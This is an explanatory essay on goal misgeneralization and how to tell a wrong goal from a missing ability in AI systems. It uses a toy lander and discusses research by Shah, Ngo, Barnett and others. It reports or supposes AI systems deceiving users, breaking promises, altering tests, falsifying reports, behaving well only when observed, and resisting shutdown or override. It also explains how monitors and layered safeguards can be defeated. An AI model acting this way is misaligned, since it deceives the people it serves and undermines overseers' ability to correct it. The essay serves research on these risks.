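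*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related fix for agents that propose a target and then estimate whether they can reach it. Better estimates stop the agents from attempting things they can't do and make them less likely to favour unsuitable targets, so both goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization become rarer. But the estimate covers only whether the agent can reach the target. It might stop an agent from chasing pictures of keys in the corner of a screen, but it would not stop a lander from flying to a crater within easy reach. In Ngo and colleagues' two-part policy, by contrast, better predictions can make the failure worse.

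Shah and colleagues illustrate premise 4 with a hypothetical scheduling assistant. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learned to arrange a user's social life, which usually meant booking restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that the user prefers video calls but books restaurants anyway, and it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. More knowledge doesn't help in this story, but only because Shah and colleagues assume the goal reading when they stipulate that the assistant already knows her preference and acts against it.

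A tester could examine a real assistant without that assumption by stating the user's preference in several ways, checking that the assistant can repeat it, and counting how many bookings are still for restaurants. If most are, premise 4 holds for that piece of information, whatever the explanation. The agent with the misleading partner went through a similar test, because its observations included its penalties and it did not change its behaviour.

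Further learning can also correct a behaviour too late. In Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns reward for chopping trees and keeps learning as it works. Trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent is clumsy, so chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes good at chopping, it usually clears the whole forest, and its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave some trees standing. In a version where an empty forest never regrows, the agent still cut down every tree, and no later learning could undo the damage. Ngo and colleagues cite this experiment when they ask whether further training would correct unwanted behaviour before it did unacceptable harm.

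Premise 4 therefore narrows to the claim that the behaviour continues, or becomes more frequent, when the system gains some stated information, training or ability, and that this lasts long enough to do serious damage. This will be true of some systems but not others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly cautious, saying that advances in capability "could" let systems pursue misaligned goals more effectively. The original premise seems more general because people ordinarily expect a goal to stay the same when beliefs change. Premise 4 therefore follows almost by definition from attributing a wrong goal, but it has to be tested if the behaviour is described neutrally.

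### Finding another way

Ngo and colleagues give one of the most careful versions of the case for premise 5, and it depends on what happens inside the system. A policy plans toward *internally represented goals*, in their sense, if it meets three conditions:

- It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
- It represents predictions about which plans would lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses these representations to choose plans that it expects to lead to certain favoured outcomes, which are its goals.

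This definition is looser than that of a mesa-optimizer because it doesn't require the policy to contain an explicit scoring function. Ngo and colleagues expect capable systems to learn *broadly scoped* goals, which apply in many contexts and over long periods. They cite InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too.

Ngo and colleagues infer that a system with broad goals would tend to seek power. Some intermediate aims, such as acquiring money or staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Ngo and colleagues also cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of possible rewards. According to the theorem, the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to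 move toward states with high power.

The internal predictions explain why a policy might use a method it never used in training. If it can predict that hiring a lawyer or copying itself to another computer would lead to a favoured outcome, it has a way to discover that plan. A record of the outcomes it has reached before does not explain why it might use a new method.

The lander's rule could never satisfy premise 5. It recovers from a gust because it keeps checking where the red ground is, but it has only three responses. If a wall stood between the craft and the crater, the rule would keep pushing the craft toward the wall. No sequence of its thruster settings would acquire fuel from someone else or disable a stop command. The lander satisfies premises 1 and 2, and would satisfy premise 3 if the crater were worse, so a neutral statement that accurately describes the lander isn't enough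 to establish the argument's conclusion.

One repair is to add a *rerouting clause*, which requires that when the tester blocks the usual route to O, the policy still reaches O by another route, and does so far more often than the comparison policies. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as the same route, since otherwise any small deviation caused by a gust would count as a new one. The tester should also use kinds of blocks that did not occur in training. The comparison policies should include simple rules, because these can be surprisingly good at getting around obstacles. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, Barnett points out that a network could collect keys in a maze by following a wall until it sees a key and then heading for it. Although that rule would not unlock a door, it would get past many new walls without any planning.

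If a system got around many unfamiliar kinds of block, it would be hard to describe its behaviour without mentioning goals. An observer using the intentional stance would attribute a goal to it, and Ngo and colleagues' three conditions would be an obvious explanation. But this wouldn't decide between a wrong goal and a missing ability. A red-seeking rover would go around a wall whether it was seeking red ground or was seeking the landing pad and mistook red ground for it. Meeting the rerouting clause is evidence that the system is directed at something, but it doesn't show whether the system's aim or its belief is at fault.

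The same holds for resisting correction. A rover that mistakes the crater for the pad would fail to arrive if someone switched it off halfway, so it would have a reason to prevent this, just as a rover that is after red ground would. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the incentive to avoid human override attaches to whatever objective a system has actually acquired, even if the intended objective was ordinary. The two readings predict different behaviour only if the correction carries information. Telling the rover "That is a crater" should stop it if it is mistaken but not if it is after red ground, and premise 4 already covers this difference.

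Premise 5 also requires a change to the outcome clause. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that learned to get humans to click "merge" on its proposed changes to software, although its developers wanted useful changes. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write good software. As the assistant learns more about the world, it instead hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself there, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

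The assistant still ends up with clicks on "merge", but does the damage on the way. A neutral statement lists end states, so it could miss the theft. To test premise 5, the tester has to include intermediate states in O, such as "the system controls money that nobody assigned to it" or "the system is still running after a stop command". Each of these states needs its own trials and comparison policies.

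A system that passed those trials would still not establish the whole argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* says that the argument for catastrophe needs many intelligent agents to pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Finding a way around a wall shows much less than that. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't connect the two, because a policy that meets the rerouting clause need not be optimal for any long-term reward. Ngo and colleagues accept a related limit, since a machine that only fetches coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives.

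The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to what premise 5 describes than any maze is, because many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, so the intended route was closed to them. But a single incident can't show what the agents would have done if other routes had been blocked too.

### Does dangerous competence need search?

Barnett's posts led to a discussion of whether a system can be dangerous without searching over plans. The participants disagreed mainly about premise 5. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, accepted that simple examples such as the lander can generalize competently toward the wrong thing. But he thought that a system needs optimization to acquire capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain about that".

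Hubinger did not deny that failures can occur without search. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described inner alignment as the problem of making the objective a model pursues match the training objective. His *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and calls the general property *objective robustness*. It also says that securing objective robustness would serve the same overall purpose as inner alignment. The dispute was therefore about which failures are dangerous enough to worry about.

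Wei Dai questioned Barnett's claim that humans are not mesa-optimizers. Dai objected that the 9/11 attackers surely searched among possible plans for ones that served their objective, and asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett replied that he meant more typical behaviour, such as walking around or looking for food, and conceded that terrorist organisations may deliberate in the way the definition requires. When Dai asked again for an example, Barnett admitted that he had not argued the point adequately. For the time being, he relied on the argument that humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, so danger can't require one. His concession about terrorist organisations weakens this argument considerably, because if people are most dangerous when they plan explicitly, their ordinary habits are poor evidence that something can be dangerous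 without planning.

Barnett wrote the lander post partly to answer Dai. Because the toy lander is unrealistic, he extended the example to an agent with the same kind of outer rule but many powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. One reader objected that computing a route involves search. Barnett replied that the search was only a tool, and that the fault lay in the outer rule that determines when to use it.

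Hubinger saw this as ordinary optimization whose objective switches with the circumstances. Barnett compared it to telling someone to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, and thought it unnatural to invent a single objective covering both. Hubinger found such piecewise objectives quite reasonable. Premise 5 doesn't depend on who is right, because on either description the agent contains something that can find a new route. Barnett's extended example shows that the fault can lie outside any search, but the agent's competence still comes partly from searching.

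Another commenter illustrated how much planning is enough to be dangerous by imagining an architect who has to build a prison for three people. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk through an open door but otherwise reads, works and talks to friends. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends a total of one hour gathering information and working on an escape plan. Bob's personality resembles Carol's, but he poses a similar security risk to Alice, although he would work a little more slowly.

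The commenter supported this by supposing that the prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. If the layers fail independently, Carol gets out only once in 100,000 attempts, when all five happen to fail together. But Bob and Alice will arrange for all five to fail at once. The commenter concluded that a system can be dangerous without being an optimizer all the time, as long as explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains an appreciable part of its behaviour.

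This supports Barnett's complaint that the original definition is too strict, but it supports Hubinger's view of danger even more, because the only low-risk prisoner is the one who never plans. It also suggests a behavioural test, in which a tester measures how often a system gets past each safeguard separately and multiplies the rates. If the system gets past all of them together far more often than that product, either the safeguards share a weakness or something in the system's behaviour is making them fail together. Testing comparison policies against the same safeguards would help show which. The tester would also need long records, because someone who checked on Bob at random moments would find him working on his escape only about one time in 24.

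Rohin Shah, the lead author of the goal misgeneralization paper, agreed with Barnett about the definition. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the strict sense, and said that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition. (Barnett had written his post right after talking to Shah, as Shah pointed out, so their agreement is not independent evidence.) Shah would describe the risk as the possibility that a system's capabilities generalize while its objective does not, with the objective defined through the intentional stance. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. It adds that if systems that meet a weaker definition cause similar problems, researchers need stronger methods to prevent them.

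The discussion under Barnett's post separated three levels of theory. The most general covers any system that generalizes badly. The middle level covers systems that can sensibly be called goal-directed and whose goal differs from the one in training. The most specific covers systems that contain an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function. Shah's formulation belongs to the middle level, so it avoids assumptions about internal search but still places the fault in the objective, which for the lander means choosing the goal reading. The formulation becomes neutral if we describe the system as staying capable but now reliably reaching an unintended outcome. That version covers premises 1 and 2, but premise 5 still needs the rerouting clause.

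Shah and colleagues later described a danger closer to what Dai had asked for. Many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as cheap clean water in rich countries and the absence of a major war. If one of them changed, a few AI systems might fail, which would change conditions for other systems and make more of them fail. No system in such a cascade has to find new routes or resist anyone. The idea is speculative, but it connects premises 1–3 to large-scale harm without relying on premise 5 or 6.

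### Good behaviour under observation

Premise 6 is the hardest to restate because it gives a reason for the good behaviour. Shah and colleagues compare two very knowledgeable and intelligent systems. One does its task as the designers intended. The other pursues an undesired goal and, "by assumption", knows that its designers may shut it down if it acts badly. Both behave identically during training, so training scores can't show which one the designers have. The example assumes a wrong goal rather than a missing ability, since a system that hides its behaviour because its designers would object does not think they want that behaviour.

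Ngo and colleagues explain how training could leave such a system in place. Suppose a policy plans toward an internal reward that differs from the one its trainers use. If it looks only one step ahead, it takes the action its internal reward favours, and training changes it until it no longer does so. If it looks further ahead, it takes the action its trainers reward, so training does little to change it, and it can follow its internal reward once training ends. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. It requires the policy to be able to plan and to have considerable knowledge of its own situation.

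*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* uses a weaker notion of "treacherous turn", which covers any system that appears to perform well in training and competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. If we replace "pursues unwanted goals" with "reaches an unwanted outcome", even the lander makes a treacherous turn, because it landed correctly as long as the pads were red. But premises 1 and 2 already cover that case. Premise 6 is supposed to add that the system behaves well because it is being trained or observed.

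A tester can express this addition without referring to knowledge or motives by saying that, on the same task, O is rare when there are signs of training or observation and common when there are none. Suppose an agent deletes other teams' files in 2 of 200 runs when a notice says that staff will review the logs, and in 90 of 200 when the notice is missing. The difference would matter to anyone deploying the agent, even if nobody could explain it.

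Systems far simpler than the one in Shah and colleagues' example can behave this way. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that reproduce and mutate, evolved to detect when they were being evaluated, stop their unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Nothing suggests that these programs understood what an evaluation was. Ngo and colleagues note that a policy can learn to exploit differences between situations during training just by detecting that different behaviours earn reward in each, without planning or broad goals.

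A behavioural substitute for premise 6 therefore exists, but it does not establish deception. The agent in the invented example might be hiding something, might have learned to be cautious around such notices, or might take the notice to mean that stricter rules apply. The contrast does make one kind of missing ability less likely, because an agent that leaves other teams' files alone whenever the notice is present can evidently tell which files are theirs.

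The substitute also fails to cover the most worrying case, because the tester can only compare conditions that the system responds to differently, and a capable system might recognise both as tests. Suppose it recognises a test 99 times out of 100 and misbehaves only when it does not. In 300 test runs, the tester would see about three incidents, or 1 per cent, far below the 80 per cent threshold used for the lander, yet the system might misbehave in nearly every run after deployment. More realistic tests would help, but Ngo and colleagues note that generating realistic data is usually harder than telling it from real data. The remaining evidence would have to come from records of actual use, which may arrive too late if the outcome is irreversible.

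## What the description cannot explain or predict

A description of a system can record what the system did, forecast what it will do in untried situations, or explain why it behaves that way, and it can do one of these without the others. A tide table compiled from past readings, for example, forecasts tomorrow's high water without explaining what causes tides. The neutral statement is mainly a record. It supports a limited forecast, because a lander that came down in the crater in 470 of 500 runs will probably do so in the next run under the same conditions. It does not explain why the lander comes down there or predict what it will do under conditions that are not on the tester's list.

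### Three landers with one record

Suppose a tester has to judge three landers, each of which produced exactly the counts in the invented trials, including the failures in dim light. The neutral statement is word for word the same for all three, but their engineers built them differently:

- The *simple lander* follows Barnett's rule. It checks where the red ground is and picks one of three thruster settings.
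- The *mistaken lander* keeps a map, which it updates from its camera and its radio, and plans a route to whatever the map marks as a pad. It marks red ground as a pad.
- The *colour-driven lander* has the same kind of map and planner. Its map marks pads correctly, but it plans a route to whatever the map marks as red.

Someone who knows how the landers work can forecast what each will do when conditions change.

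| Change | Simple lander | Mistaken lander | Colour-driven lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio message that the red ground is a crater and the blue ground is the pad | Crater | Pad | Crater |
| Camera that can see red in dim light | Crater | Crater | Crater |
| Sensor that detects flags | Crater | Pad, if the map uses the sensor to mark pads | Crater |
| Wall in front of the crater, with a gap at one end | Stuck at the wall | Crater | Crater |

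The wall distinguishes the simple lander from the two that can plan, but it doesn't show whether a planning lander is mistaken. The better camera doesn't distinguish between any of them, but the flag sensor may reveal which one is mistaken.

The neutral statement supports none of these forecasts. A tester who had only the record and thought the three designs equally likely would put the chance of a crater landing after the radio message at about 63 per cent (two-thirds of 94 per cent). That figure is wrong for all three designs, since two would still land in the crater about 94 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever would. The tester would learn more from one trial with the message than from another 500 runs under the old conditions.

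The message has to be one that the two planning landers would respond to differently. If the tester radioed that the ground in the crater was brown, both would turn away, because one uses colour to find pads and the other seeks the colour itself. A mistaken lander that distrusted its radio would ignore the correction and look colour-driven. So although landing on the pad after the message is strong evidence of a mistake, landing in the crater is weaker evidence of a wrong goal.

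The landers also need different explanations. The mistaken lander flew to the crater because its map was wrong, and the colour-driven lander did so because its planner was aiming at red. The neutral statement, that this policy usually lands there, only repeats the observation. An explanation is useful because it lets a tester predict a whole column of the table from one fact about the lander. The tester can add those results to the neutral statement only after running each trial.

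### The case for keeping goals

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* replied to Barnett that speaking only of malign generalization is too limiting. The co-author agreed with much of Barnett's complaint and said that, in hindsight, the paper should have considered a broader range of causes, but expected solutions to come from "taking an opinionated view on the structure of agents". Researchers would have to state the view's assumptions, explain why it applies to real systems, and show how to exploit the structure it describes. The co-author wasn't sure mesa-optimization was the right view, but thought the right one would involve goals in some way.

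An engineer who knows that a lander has a map and a planner can check the map for errors, correct it by radio, or replace the planner's target. If the engineer knows only where the lander comes down, they can only intervene on the lander as a whole.

Rohin Shah answered that if the definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't fit humans, it can't be the right view, and that researchers should go back to using malign generalization while they look for a better one. In response, the co-author separated two claims that the original paper had combined. The co-author was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward that selected it. The second claim identifies a possible source of malign generalization, and it requires only a distinction between what a system is after and what its training rewarded,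 which even an observer who uses the intentional stance can draw.

This weaker claim is still not neutral, because applying it to a lander with this record means having already decided between a wrong goal and a missing ability. The claim is true of the colour-driven lander, whose target differs from the one its designers rewarded, but false of the mistaken lander, which pursues the target its designers wanted using a bad map.

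The co-author also thought goals might be more than a convenient way to describe behaviour. Neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals, and people experience motives directly. If trained networks contain similar processes, an investigator might be able to find a goal in a network, as an engineer could find the target in the colour-driven lander's planner.

### The case for a bare description

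Barnett answered that a wrong theory does more damage than no theory. When people don't understand a phenomenon well, he argued, they should describe what they observe, because relying too heavily on a model leads to wrong conclusions about why things happen. His example was a team that uses interpretability tools to find the objective a network is maximizing. If the network has no explicit objective, the team will struggle to find one. A team that examined the simple lander would find only three thruster settings, and might mistakenly conclude that nothing was wrong.

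In one real case, CoinRun, the critic network's estimates wrongly suggested that the agent would stop at the end wall. A bare record of the earlier runs would have given no forecast for a wall that the agent could pass through. Having no forecast is better than acting confidently on a wrong one. But someone deciding whether to deploy a system has to forecast, and without a stated theory will probably rely on an unstated one.

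The co-author accepted Barnett's general principle but applied it differently, considering goal-directedness acceptable but optimization too theoretical. The co-author thought researchers should describe their worries both in terms of goals and in terms of what they could observe. The disagreement therefore depends on whether describing worries in terms of goals improves forecasts enough to justify the risk of being wrong.

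### Probable and predictive

Shah has proposed two conditions that any definition of "objective" should meet before people use it to forecast what AI systems will do. The definition should be *probable*, meaning there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It should also be *predictive*, meaning that someone who knows that a system has an objective, and how it behaved on a limited set of training data, can forecast important parts of its behaviour in new situations. Shah's example is whether the system will turn on its developers once it can do so successfully.

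He went through six definitions and found that none met both conditions. The table gives his verdicts and adds what each definition would mean for the simple lander.

| What "objective" means | For the simple lander | Probable | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Land between the flags | Yes | No |
| A measure that an internal search uses to score outcomes | None, since the rule runs no search | No | Yes |
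| Whatever a process loosely resembling optimization works toward | Red ground | Yes | No |
| Any function that fits the behaviour everywhere, however contrived | Do whatever the rule outputs | Yes | No |
| A simple function that fits the behaviour everywhere | Reach red ground, though walls spoil the fit | No | Yes |
| A function that fits the behaviour in training | Reach red ground, or reach the flags | Yes | No |

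The central difficulty, in the last row, is that many functions fit the same training behaviour but differ on everything else, so knowing that one fits does little to predict other behaviour. Shah argues that choosing the simplest doesn't help much, because quite different functions can be about equally simple. A stricter definition, such as one that requires an internal search with an explicit measure, would support predictions, but he sees no strong argument that deep learning will produce systems that meet it.

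One critic objected that the same reasoning would rule out talking about other people's goals, which would be absurd. The critic argued that people predict each other well by thinking about motives, and that both humans and advanced AI systems are large neural networks that learn many tasks. Shah replied that people have a great deal of experience with other humans and can also consult their own minds, and that neither advantage carries over to AI. When the critic asked about aliens who had landed the day before, Shah said he would avoid attributing goals to them too. He might well predict that they would keep doing what they had done so far, which resembles attributing a goal, but he would be much less certain than his critic.

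The neutral statement easily meets a version of the first condition, because the trials of a tested system show whether the statement holds. It does badly on the second condition, because it predicts behaviour only in the circumstances it lists. Outside those circumstances, it supports at most the kind of guess Shah would make about the aliens.

Shah's own suggestion comes close to fixing this. He recommends saying that a system has tended to do X in training and will probably do Z in a new situation Y because of some reason R. The neutral statement can record what the system has done, but a forecast also needs the reason. For the mistaken lander, a tester might write, "After a radio correction, this lander will probably fly to the blue pad, because it plans from a map that accepts corrections." The sentence doesn't contain the word "objective", but it gives a forecast that would be wrong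 for the other two landers. The forecast therefore depends on the stated reason, which may or may not mention a goal.

### Goals fitted afterwards

A related criticism is aimed at watching a system and then writing down a reward function that its behaviour maximizes. The dispute began with an argument that trained agents would tend to avoid being switched off. The argument assumed that training gives an agent a goal drawn at random from all the goals that fit its training rewards. A critic who had studied a maze-solving network objected that this assumption had already failed as a prediction.

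During that network's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the upper right of the maze. A goal that fits the training rewards can assign any values to mazes outside training. For example, it could reward the mouse in those mazes only for sitting in the bottom-left square. Under most of these goals, the mouse would go neither to the cheese nor to the upper right, so the assumption gave almost no probability to what the network did. The critic had instead predicted, before seeing any results, that the mouse would tend to go to the upper right and look for cheese more strongly once there.

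This example uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can be. Suppose each new maze has 100 squares where the mouse might end up. If the goal is drawn at random, each square is equally likely, so the upper-right corner has a probability of 0.01. A rival hypothesis gives the corner a probability of 0.8. If the mouse goes to the corner in three new mazes, the probability of that result is 0.8³, or 0.512, under the rival hypothesis and 0.01³, or one in a million, under the random goal.

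A defender of reward functions argued that a policy can act as if it were maximizing a reward without representing one anywhere inside it, just as an object has momentum whatever someone writes on its label. A critic agreed that people can nearly always rationalize behaviour this way afterwards, but denied that this helps predict how a system will generalize. The researcher who made the original argument accepted that the set of all goals that fit an agent's behaviour does not predict what it will do in general, and claimed only that the set could still predict a tendency to seek power.

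The researchers who examined the maze network also showed how elaborate an account fitted to behaviour can become. The mouse's choices depended on the cheese's distance from the upper-right corner and on the number of steps between the cheese and the square where the mouse had to choose a path. To reproduce both effects, the researchers suggested a mouse that values being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts later rewards, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. This account gives the mouse both an odd goal and a false belief. The researchers doubted that such an account would survive detailed checking, but thought it deserved a fair test.

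The tester has to name the outcome before the test trials begin, so the neutral statement cannot simply be fitted to whatever the system does in them. But a summary of tested behaviour gives no reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, whether it describes a goal or an outcome.

A fitted goal can predict behaviour if its author fixes it before testing it on new cases. Brown and Young's object scores passed such a test on choices left out of the fitting. But each object needed its own score, so the 24 scores alone would not have predicted how the agents would treat a new object.

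### Siding with the grader

Real language models can raise the same problem as the landers. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* often scores a model's outputs. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and observing how it then behaved. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on this belief.

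The method works like the radio message to the landers:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. Write a matching set in which the two preferences are the other way round.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
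4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each behaviour occurs.

The documents describe only what the authorities prefer and never show a model acting on those preferences, so imitation can't explain a change in behaviour. A simpler version, which described one authority at a time, had failed. When the documents described EU law as favouring a certain coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must favour it too. Its behaviour changed about equally whichever authority the documents described. Using two authorities with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

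Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, it again worked for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. The model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on those tasks, perhaps because the original model already did and the training had not fully overcome this.

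They then applied the method to *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The training run was meant to increase capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its work. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87 per cent of runs if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 9 per cent if the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The difference in documents therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 late in training, but only about 2 early on.

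Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise in close to 87 per cent of runs. A tester with only a neutral record of this behaviour could have expected the rate to continue, but would have had no reason to think that articles about a grader's preferences would cut it to 9 per cent. The hypothesis that the model seeks reward gave such a reason. Højmark and colleagues expected the late checkpoint to respond more strongly than the early one, and it did. The pattern also appeared in a different task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

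They also expected models that had learned to cheat for reward to be more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to alter the tests that checked their code. On a harmless question of coding style, the documents' average effect in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a record of altered test files would not have suggested any link to coding style.

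Once the trials are over, a tester can report the results neutrally, as in "After training on documents about a grader that rewards honesty, this checkpoint broke its promise in 9 per cent of runs." The goal-level hypothesis was useful for choosing which documents to write. Without it, a tester could have tried many documents on other subjects and found nothing.

The results do not show what the model's final goal is. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The two would behave alike while the grader was watching, but the second would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that had lost all influence over it. A reward-seeking model can also be wrong about whether a grader is present, so the same model can have both an unwanted goal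 and a false belief.

The interpretation also depends on Højmark and colleagues' assumption that the documents change the model's beliefs about the authorities and nothing else that matters. Behaviour alone can't confirm this, and they did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks before and after. They suspect that the honesty documents made promises more salient in general, since both sets pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. This can't easily explain the gap between the two versions of the late checkpoint, which were trained on equal amounts of text about honesty. But the rise over training comes from a single run of one model family, and they caution that a more capable model might notice the altered belief and hide how it responds.

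### What varied training favours

Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency in models that already had it. Forecasting whether training will produce the tendency is a different task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework that could help with it, called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about these changes have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers common ground for testing them.

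One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, offers this as a hypothesis and shows how it could happen. In each environment, a model can do well either by using a local skill or by thinking about what the grader will reward. Practice in one environment may also strengthen the habit of thinking about the grader in others, while a local skill carries over less well. In a much simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each training step adds 1 unit to a local skill in its own environment and nothing elsewhere. It also adds 0.3 units to grader-directed thinking in that environment and 0.1 in every other. After 100 steps split evenly between two environments, the local skill reaches 50 units in each and grader-directed thinking reaches 20. If the 100 steps are split evenly among 20 environments instead, the local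 skill reaches 5 units in each and grader-directed thinking reaches 11.

In the toy model, reward-seeking can win with enough different environments, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more environments this takes. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average, that it carries over at least as well as local skills, and that improving one way of doing a task never helps the other. The model's author calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes checking them on small language models before trusting the forecast. One reader wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn, and noted that arithmetic also works in many environments, so a skill's breadth alone does not show that it is reward-seeking.

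A neutral statement describes a policy that already exists, so a tester could not use it to predict what a different mix of training tasks would produce. The tester could measure cheating at several checkpoints and extend the trend, but the trend would hold only if the mix stayed the same. A neutral statement would also list related behaviours as separate outcomes. If a reward-seeking model altered tests in one environment and flattered a judge in another, the tester would need a hypothesis about what the two behaviours have in common to expect them to rise together.

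That hypothesis need not be about goals, though. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives the answer, and w̄ is the average weight. The first term is *selection*, in which a trait spreads because answers that show it tend to get high reward. The second is *transmission*, in which the trait itself changes during training. If half of all answers show a trait, and training gives those answers a weight of 1.2 and the rest 0.8, selection alone raises the trait's share from 50 to 60 per cent.

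The researchers tested the equation while training a language model on school mathematics problems. They tracked features of the model's internal activity without having to decide whether any feature was a goal, a belief or an ability. They kept the way they scored each feature fixed, so that only selection could act. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would become stronger or weaker, but not by how much.

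The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to forecast behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. It multiplies how often a behaviour occurs at the start by its average advantage, which is how much better than average it scores. Each batch of training pushes the model toward the behaviour in proportion to this product. In an invented example, a behaviour found in 2 per cent of attempts with an average advantage of 1.5 would get a push of 0.03, while one found in 40 per cent with an advantage of 0.2 would get 0.08. The report finds that, across 318 training runs, the product predicts actual gains better than the starting frequency alone.

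A vocabulary suited to such forecasts might avoid both bare records and talk of goals. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current language for describing these models is holding back alignment research, and that a better one would match how training works. A *cognitive pattern* is a computation inside a system that influences its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. For example, a robot might have a rule to grab rubbish whenever its rubbish detector responds near the centre of its view. The simple lander's response to red ground is also a cognitive pattern, and describing it fully explains the crash without deciding whether the lander was mistaken. Of the other two landers, one would have a pattern of marking red ground as a pad and the other a pattern of planning a route to red ground, so the vocabulary can still separate a missing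 ability from a wrong goal where that distinction exists.

Selection can't always favour one such pattern over another. While every pad was red, the mistaken lander and the colour-driven lander landed in the same places and earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either. The same difficulty affects the forecast about varied training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related goals plausible, and that these goals change what people should worry about. Suppose one model seeks a high score and another seeks whatever keeps it in use. Both would do well across many environments, and a tester could distinguish them only with a case where the high-scoring answer would lead the developers to withdraw the model.

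## Choosing a remedy when the cause is unsettled

Engineers often have to respond to a failure before anyone has found a way to tell whether a wrong goal or a missing ability caused it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists the main families of remedy for misgeneralization, including more varied training data, extra weight on evidence against the unintended goal, maintaining several interpretations of the training data, and intervening directly on learned concepts. The list groups remedies by technique, but when the cause is unsettled, it is more useful to ask whether each remedy would still help if the guess about the cause is wrong.

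### Limits and monitoring

The quickest remedy is to keep the system out of the conditions in which it reaches the unwanted outcome. The red-seeking lander can be used wherever the pad is the only red ground, whether it mistakes red ground for a pad or has red ground as its goal, but it can't be used at other sites. The permitted sites should also resemble ones where the lander has already done well, because the neutral statement can't be used to predict what it will do in untried conditions. If the system satisfies the rerouting clause, it may get around a barrier, so a tester should test the barrier before anyone relies on it.

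Monitoring for the named outcome doesn't require knowing the cause either. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 1 landing in 1,000 ends in a crater, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of good landings. In 100,000 landings it will catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven will be genuine. A monitor that checks only where the craft came to rest also can't prevent a bad landing. One that checks for a descent toward red ground outside the flags leaves time to intervene, but will probably raise more false alarms.

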